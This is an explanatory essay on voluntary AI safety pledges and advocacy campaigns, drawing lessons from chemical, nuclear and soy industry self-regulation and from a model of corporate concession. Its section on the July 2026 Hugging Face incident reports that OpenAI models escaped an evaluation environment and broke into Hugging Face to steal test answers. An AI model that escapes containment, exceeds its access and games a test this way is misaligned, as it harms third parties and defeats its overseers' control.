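# Corporate Pledges and Coalitions as Tools of AI Safety Advocacy

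## Background: how AI safety came to rely on company promises

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a company's public promise to act in a way the law does not require. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from AI systems, companies have pledged since 2023 to test models before release, protect them from theft, let outsiders examine them and, in some cases, stop work if the dangers prove too great. The most important pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments asked for many of these pledges, and advocacy groups asked for others. Advocacy groups also put much of their effort into holding companies to promises they have already made.

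The most elaborate kind of pledge is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, say in helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards ready before going further. A framework may include a pause clause, in which the company promises to stop training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Some promises are conditional pledges, which take effect only if other named parties make or keep the same promise.

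A pressure campaign is an organised attempt to make a company, the target, give or keep a promise. The campaign's demand is the specific act it wants from the company. Scholars call this private politics, because the campaigners press the company directly instead of going through government. A coalition is a group of organisations that press for the same thing together, though they often disagree about much else. In an early AI case, Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google dropped that promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

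### Why advocates turned to promises

Many of the people who ask for pledges would rather have laws, but in the United States, Congress has not passed one for frontier AI. When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), blamed "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". A year later little had changed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a Congress at an impasse and a president opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete.

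The small number of companies training the most capable models also favours this approach. A campaign that persuades five or six of them has persuaded most of the leading American developers. The same campaign has much less influence on developers in China, which is one reason the companies keep raising the subject of competition.

Some advocates also see promises as a route to law. Wildeford's example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. A practice that companies have already tried is easier to write into law because legislators can see that it works. But a company can also offer a voluntary measure to make a law less likely or weaker, which is known as forestalling regulation. Ee and O’Brien raised both possibilities in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published within weeks of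 the first big set of AI pledges, when they asked whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". There is evidence for both from the three years that followed.

### From the White House to Seoul, 2023–2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included having insiders and outside experts test their systems before release and guarding their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also announced a coming executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial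 Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signer the following summer, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Biden issued the executive order in autumn 2023, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

Ee and O'Brien noticed that the July text committed companies to look for dangers but did not tie release decisions to what the tests found. Safety frameworks were supposed to fill that gap. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) has explained that it hoped the policy would force discipline inside the company and also start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied it and governments eventually drew on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In all, 11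 companies besides Anthropic have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The British and South Korean governments then asked companies more widely to adopt the idea. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Signers outside the United States included Samsung and Naver in South Korea, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included a pause clause: signers would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The deadline seems to have helped. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, counted new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon,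 xAI and G42, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signers that month.

### State laws and a looser pledge, 2025–2026

Two states then wrote part of this practice into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also protects whistleblowers, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). John Eden expects the act to take effect on 1 January 2027.

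Neither law passed easily. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the final New York text required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. A week before the signing, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning that federal rules would override or block them. Even so, Williams and Freund trace both state laws, and parts of the EU's AI Act, to the companies' voluntary frameworks, which is the best evidence so far for the building-block view.

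Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened the original framework by releasing version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pause clause. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but moved several stronger ones from its own promises into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It also wrote that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly", so the outside help it had counted on in 2023 had not come.

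How large a retreat this was depends on how firm the old promise had been. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a strong one that nobody would follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless from any company. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

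### The Hugging Face incident and the autumn of 2026

That same month, an accident influenced the companies more than any campaign had. On 16 July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated intruder had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI called "even more capable".

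OpenAI had been evaluating the models in a controlled environment. They escaped from it, made a multi-step plan, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying the attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. The incident is awkward for the 2023 pledges, which asked companies to test models before release, because the harm arose during testing.

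Other AI executives were among those who quickly pressed OpenAI to explain itself. The company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Advocates also organised, and a letter followed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and judges that it put frontier companies and supporters of a pause at least partly on the same side. Other incidents added to the concern, and by the end of September Duball was writing of "a flood of AI cybersecurity incidents" that had helped bring safety concerns to a head.

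By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were all saying AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the technology. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

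The federal government answered with another pledge. It had been negotiating voluntary standards for new models since before the incident became public, as Stan (2026) reported at the start of July in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually called the White House Accord. Its four points cover internal controls, staff with the power to oversee them, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it. The Biden administration had presented its pledges as a step towards legislation. Trump opposed legislation when he offered his, so the Accord looks much more like a substitute for it, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg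 called the Accord "a start".

The Accord originally had no dates either. In early December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. There is not yet a deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Dumfries House Principles were released on 4 December, following a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles had convened in Scotland in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the ten principles. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.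 The principles set out values, so a campaigner would struggle to show that any company had breached one.

### Who takes part

AI companies make the promises and also lobby over the laws that might replace them. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project compare companies' actions with their promises and publicise the gaps. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which organises protests, and ControlAI, which concentrates on legislators, want far stricter limits than any company has offered. Such groups can raise or lower support for more moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. Research bodies supply much of the evidence and expert authority. METR tests models for dangerous abilities, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety, and the Center for AI Safety gathered the signatures of leading scientists and executives for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Industry-funded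 opponents of these groups include political funds that spend to defeat candidates who favour strict AI laws.

### Promises, conduct and danger

The value of a pledge depends on whether companies keep it and whether keeping it would reduce the danger. A campaign's output is the promise itself, such as a signature or a published framework. Conduct is what the company then does, and the outcome is the change in risk. Advocates ultimately care about the outcome, but they find it the hardest to observe.

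A company can make a pledge and do very little to keep it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Companies do sometimes act on their promises. Anthropic says its safety framework pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the tier of safeguards that includes them in May 2025. This is the company's own account of its motives, and it might have built the filters anyway.

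It is hard to tell whether company promises made anyone safer, because even Anthropic is unsure how large the risk from its own models is. The company says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies end.

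A company could also keep its pledge fully and leave the world no safer, if it paused and a less careful rival took its place. And a pledge can distort the measurements it depends on. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare it.

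## Deciding whether a voluntary pledge is worth asking for

A campaign can win a pledge that improves a company's reputation without changing its behavior. AI pledges are too recent, and their effect on risk too hard to measure, to show how often this happens, but other industries have longer records. Economists have estimated what would have happened without pledges in the chemical and soy industries. They found that the chemical industry's scheme did not reduce pollution and may have increased it, while a pact among soy traders prevented about a third of the deforestation that would otherwise have happened on Amazon land suitable for soy.

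### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the industry's own polls showed most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

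Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed the programmes a company should run but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone.

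King and Lenox had unusually good data for checking whether this worked, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. So were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in the more polluting branches of the industry.

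Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Firms again improved more slowly as members, but this difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped its members improve, but they were more cautious about saying that it had held them back.

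The industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully point to great progress. But the extra progress after 1990 came almost entirely from firms outside Responsible Care. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards firms that had not joined, in which case it did some good by prompting those firms to improve.

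The programme's reputation did not suffer much. In 2002 the industry could point out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative of its kind, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

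### Adverse selection

Members might have looked bad for two reasons. One is adverse selection, in which the worst firms join a scheme for cover. The other is moral hazard, in which firms relax once they have joined because membership protects them from criticism. King and Lenox call this protection a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when every member carries the same badge. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which a firm that does nothing still benefits from the good name that others have earned.

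A voluntary pledge wastes everyone's time if bad firms join and behave as they would have anyway, and it does harm if firms relax because they have joined. The difference matters a great deal to a campaign, but simply comparing members with non-members won't show which has happened. That comparison can also make a scheme look worse than it is if it's full of firms that find pollution hard to cut, or better than it is if it's full of firms that were about to clean up anyway.

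In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from the effect of the kind of firm that joins. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, and if it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. New Jersey politics has no other obvious effect on pollution in Louisiana. If plants that became members for reasons like this pollute less than similar plants outside the scheme, the scheme is probably the cause.

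The method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that cleaner technology does not spread from one of a company's plants to another. It also does not work for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample the economists used other influences, including whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%, so growth alone does not explain the increase.

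The earlier version, with a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, has less dramatic results. Before correcting for the kind of firm that joined, members' plants emitted about 20% more pollution per employee. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so most of the raw difference was due to adverse selection. Even at the end of the error range most favourable to the programme, the reduction in pollution was only 2%.

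The two versions give different estimates of how much harm Responsible Care did, so the 15.9% figure doesn't deserve much weight. But both found, as King and Lenox did, that the program did not make its members cleaner. This is strong evidence against pledges in which companies write vague promises, grade themselves and face no penalty.

By 2002 the trade association had replaced the programme's old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, and in 2005 it made outside certification compulsory for all members, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Outside critics can apparently get a weak scheme strengthened, although here compulsory certification came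 more than fifteen years after the first promise.

### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like Responsible Care, it is an industry body created after a frightening accident, but it also sends inspectors to its members' plants. When a member ignores it, it can turn to a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

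The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox draw on, judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Part of the explanation is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Another part is that a second serious accident at any plant would have hurt every company that owned a reactor, which is why his 1994 book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety had less reason to fear losing business to one that did not.

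Aviation has a different kind of voluntary scheme, which collects information rather than judging companies. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The waiver is attractive only because the regulator could otherwise fine the pilot or suspend a licence, so this scheme also depends on the state.

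Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups were key to making both safer. They rely on case histories, expert assessments and incident statistics. This evidence is weaker than the chemical studies because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention in passing, almost every firm in a concentrated industry joins at about the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. Nuclear plants became safer after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but the federal regulator also changed its rules after the accident, and it is close to impossible to separate the effect of those changes from that of the industry group.

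### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced that their members would stop buying soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. These members handled about 90% of the soy trade in the region. The pledge was meant to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

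A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it mapped soy fields by satellite and compared them with the government's deforestation maps. It then used a public register of rural properties to find out who owned the offending fields, and listed the farms that had broken the rules. Traders had to consult the list before buying. In total, the group found violations on only 1.4% of the land under soy in the Amazon.

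High compliance with the Amazon Soy Moratorium does not prove that it reduced deforestation, and Brazil was tightening its forest laws in the same years. To isolate the moratorium's effect, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, combined three comparisons. They compared deforestation before and after the moratorium began in 2006. They compared Amazon land where soy can grow with Amazon land where it cannot, because a general crackdown on clearing would affect both. They then made the same comparison in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where the moratorium did not apply but the soy market was similar.

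Within the Amazon, yearly deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy land than on other land. Soy land in the Cerrado also improved somewhat, so the estimated effect of the moratorium is lower, at 0.66 points. This is 35% (±16 points) less deforestation than there would otherwise have been, and it saved about 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometres of forest over ten years. The effect equals about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on this land between 2002 and 2016, so most of the decline had other causes. Some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado.

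The most useful finding for anyone designing a pledge comes from Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state. The soy moratorium applied to the whole Amazon, but the working group monitored only some areas, and only some farms were on the property register. Yearly deforestation fell by 1.53 percentage points on farms that were both monitored and registered, but the moratorium had no detectable effect on farms that were neither. Registration without the traders' threat to stop buying also had no detectable effect.

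The moratorium has since collapsed under political and legal pressure, not because the traders were cheating. Soy farmers had long complained that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets Amazon landowners clear 20% of their property. Mato Grosso and other states passed laws withdrawing tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards exceeded the legal minimum. Meanwhile, Brazil's competition authority was investigating a complaint that the traders had acted as a cartel. In January 2026 the main traders' association withdrew from the pact, and large traders outside the association, including Amaggi and Glencore, also left. By July no signatories remained, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

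The Supreme Court had sent both disputes to mediation in March, as Dialogue Earth reported. On 12 August it ruled that both the pact and the state laws penalising its members were constitutional. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) notes that the traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. The court also ended the competition authority's case, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026), but the traders have not returned. *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned at the end of November.

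Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, expect the moratorium's end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of nearly half that. They are not neutral, since Reis works for WWF-Brazil, which took part in the court case in the moratorium's defence, but their forecast extends the 2020 estimate, which used a sound method. They also found that soy farmers near the moratorium's boundary received about the same prices on either side, which casts doubt on the claim that it cost farmers much. The states acted against it anyway, which shows that a pledge can work for years at a modest cost and still create opponents strong enough to end it.

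### What the better schemes had in common

The evidence is strongest for inspection, because the amount of it varied within a single scheme. The soy pledge worked where someone was checking compliance, with no visible effect elsewhere. Inspectors also need something to measure. Satellites could detect cleared forest, and King and Lenox used emissions reports to discover that Responsible Care, under which chemical companies graded themselves, was failing. They warn that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible", because companies do not have to report their results.

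A company or farm also has to lose something when it breaks the rules. A farmer on the working group's list could not sell to the buyers of 90% of the region's soy. A nuclear operator risked a visit from the regulator, and a chemical company risked an embarrassing meeting. Competition law makes it hard for an industry to organise penalties by itself, which is one reason the chemical association was so gentle. The Brazilian traders came under investigation for enforcing their penalties. It is often safer for someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, to impose the penalty. Large customers also give cage-free egg pledges their force, while the Bangladesh factory safety accord was a binding contract.

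Shared losses can lead companies to create a voluntary scheme, but they don't ensure that it will work. Chemical companies suffered together after Bhopal, as nuclear companies had after Three Mile Island. The chemical companies created a scheme in response, but it didn't work. King and Lenox think this is because the companies were protecting a shared reputation. An association can do that by improving public opinion of the industry without dealing with the hazard. Publicity can't solve the problem for fishermen who overfish, because they lose the fish themselves.

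Government support can range from the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant to the free satellite maps that the soy traders used. It can also turn into opposition, as it did in Mato Grosso. Some industries make pledges to forestall regulation, a strategy economists have modelled.

King's own list of features that effective schemes share is similar: pressure from campaign groups or threatened regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Four industries are too few to show which feature matters most, particularly since the successful schemes had several at once.

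Adverse selection is a smaller problem in AI than it was in chemicals, because nearly all the leading American developers have signed the main pledges. For the same reason, a signature reveals very little about a company, and researchers have no similar group of non-signers to compare with the signers. The risk that companies relax after signing is no smaller.

The AI industry has some of the features that helped elsewhere, but several of them only on paper:

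| Feature | Experience elsewhere | AI industry in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies, nearly all taking part | Present in nuclear power and soy | **Yes** among leading American developers; much weaker in China |
| Outside inspection | Present in nuclear power and soy; missing from Responsible Care until the 2000s | **Partly.** The White House Accord's signers have promised to hire auditors, but no audit has a deadline |
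| A public measure of results | Satellite maps for soy; emissions reports for chemicals | **No.** Nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |
| A penalty for breaking the promise | Lost sales in soy; the regulator in nuclear power | **Barely.** The Accord has none, though California can seek civil penalties under its own law |
| Losses shared across the industry | Present in nuclear power and chemicals, but not enough by itself | **Partly.** Rival executives pressed OpenAI for answers after the Hugging Face incident, but its competitors did not have to pay for the damage |
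| Concentrated buyers who insist on the pledge | Decisive in soy | **No.** Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers, signed the Accord, but the Accord does not commit it to refusing sales to companies that break their promises |
| A credible state behind the scheme | Present in nuclear power and aviation; hostile in Mato Grosso | **Partly.** California and New York have laws, but Congress has none and the president opposes one |

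On this record, another general statement of principles from the leading developers would not be worth much of a campaign's effort, because the industry has already signed plenty of them. A better goal is a pledge that supplies something missing, such as a firm date for publishing an audit or a large customer's promise to stop buying from a company that fails one. These pledges are harder to win because the companies making them would have to give something up.

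A weak pledge may still be worth asking for because legislators might later build on it, as California and New York did with the companies' safety frameworks. But a campaign that relies on this needs a plan for getting the law passed. Otherwise, the pledge can stay weak for a long time while its members get credit for it, as happened with Responsible Care.

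## Choosing which company to press

A company rarely makes a promise that could hurt its business unless it expects refusing to hurt more. Advocacy groups cannot fine a company or shut it down, so they have to find another way to make refusing harmful. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) traced their influence to the possibility that the public will support them. The public doesn't have to support them yet, as long as the company thinks it might.

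Baron, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), gives the example of Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola over HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Facing the prospect of bad press around the world, Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Neither its manufacturing costs nor its competition with Pepsi had prompted the campaign.

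### When a company gives way

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned this idea into a formal model. A campaign makes the company an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for agreeing, such as public praise, and some harm for refusing, such as a boycott. The company agrees if its profit after agreeing, plus the reward, is at least as large as its present profit minus the harm.

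A threat might come to nothing, for example because the activists cannot raise the money to carry it out. Baron and Diermeier allow for this in a footnote by multiplying both the reward and the harm by the chance that the activists can deliver them. Rewards are usually small. The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group that supplies many of their examples, did not believe that its praise helped a company much. Without the reward, the condition for conceding is:

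cost of conceding < chance that the campaign hurts the company × loss if it does

Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the sums say. Baron and Diermeier write *p* for the probability that a company is responsive, meaning that it follows the condition above. The activists have to carry out their threat only if the company refuses, so a campaign against a responsive company is cheaper on average. In the simplest version of the model, the most that the activists should ask for is:

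change demanded = γ(*p*α + (1 − *p*)β) / (2η²αβ(1 − *p*))

Here γ is the value that the activists put on each unit of change, η is what each unit costs the company, and α and β measure how expensive it is to deliver rewards and harm. The demand should be larger when the company is more responsive or easier to hurt. η matters most because it is squared in the formula. Doubling η cuts both the best demand and the activists' expected gain to a quarter, because a given threat produces less change and is also less worth making.

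### A cheap demand and an expensive one

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, and a campaign has a one-in-four chance of costing it 1% of that, or $400 million. The company's expected loss is then $100 million. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any developer's reported revenue.

| | Office access for outside evaluators | Four-month delay to the next model |
|---|---|---|
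| Source of the cost | Desks, laptops, security checks and staff time | Customers worth 15% of revenue leave for rivals during the delay |
| Cost of conceding | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Expected loss from refusing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Company's decision | **Concede** | **Refuse** |

Better odds alone would not make it worthwhile for the company to agree to a delay. Even a campaign that was certain to succeed would cost the company only $400 million, a fifth of what the delay would cost. With a one-in-four chance of success, the campaign would have to threaten a loss of $8 billion, or 20% of the company's yearly revenue, to match that cost.

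Picking a bigger or smaller company doesn't help to win the delay either, because the cost of the delay and the size of the threat both grow with revenue. The delay costs 5% of a year's revenue and the threat is worth 0.25%, so the delay costs 20 times as much as the threat at a company of any size. Size does matter for access, which costs roughly the same everywhere. Any developer with revenue above $4 billion would grant it, while one with $2 billion would expect to lose only $5 million by refusing, less than access would cost.

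The campaign for access could still fail. If evaluators had a one-in-ten chance of leaking a secret worth $1 billion, the company's expected cost of granting access would rise from $10 million to $110 million, and it would refuse. The campaign might then have to accept strict security rules for the evaluators.

The events of September 2026 loosely fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI quickly promised access for outside evaluators, but the proposals for slowing AI development depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation, ABC News reported. Amodei presented Anthropic's promise of access as unilateral, so it isn't good evidence that pressure works. Executives may also agree to sacrifices that they should refuse under the model, because they share the campaign's fears or think the sacrifices are exaggerated. Amodei argued that a speed limit on AI systems that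 improve themselves would give up fairly little strategic advantage.

### Which companies have conceded

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies in the sample (37%) conceded. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

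These rates are probably too high for an ordinary campaign. They cover boycotts that made the national news, and *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) points out that companies probably conceded nothing in boycotts that didn't. Activists also tend to choose companies that they expect to concede, and the rates combine cheap demands with expensive ones. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement that it considered racist, Toyota could withdraw the advertisement at little cost. But it also announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses, so a campaign over a small demand can sometimes win a larger concession.

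King found that companies were more likely to concede to boycotts that received a lot of press coverage. Coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen, but an earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. King concluded that a boycott works mainly by damaging a company's reputation and may not need to reduce its sales.

Investors also seem to react to press coverage of boycotts. In his 2011 study, King found that continued coverage led to further falls in the company's share price. Large companies were more vulnerable to both falling share prices and press attention. Companies with money to spare were better at protecting their share price. A good reputation also protected the share price at first, but it attracted more coverage.

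On this evidence, a promising target is large, well known and recently embarrassed. OpenAI met all three conditions after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It also helps if ordinary people buy the company's products. Baron and Diermeier cite research on the animal rights group PETA, whose campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics companies but failed with pharmaceutical ones. Frontier developers are in between, since most sell to both the public and businesses.

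A company's response also depends on which group makes the request. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, collected data on more than 600 environmental actions against companies in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They argue that a request's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company, so no company is an easy target for everyone. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* reports that companies have responded better to groups with more money and to requests the public considers legitimate. Companies were also more likely to agree when a group had targeted several of them.

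That last finding seems to conflict with King's view, described by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that the most successful boycotts focus press attention on a single famous company. The Rainforest Action Network did both by targeting one company at a time and making it obvious that its competitors would be next. A company that has just accepted a costly demand wants its rivals to accept it too. When Citigroup agreed to the network's demands on financing environmentally damaging projects, the bank's chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same.

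### Press releases instead of change

Companies can also try to repair their image without doing what the campaign wants. McDonnell and King compared 221 boycott targets with 221 similar companies that were not boycotted. They counted press releases about good works, such as charity, disaster relief and support for the arts, in the six months before and after each boycott began. The targets' average rose from 2.4 to 3.4 releases, while the other companies' average fell slightly. None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott.

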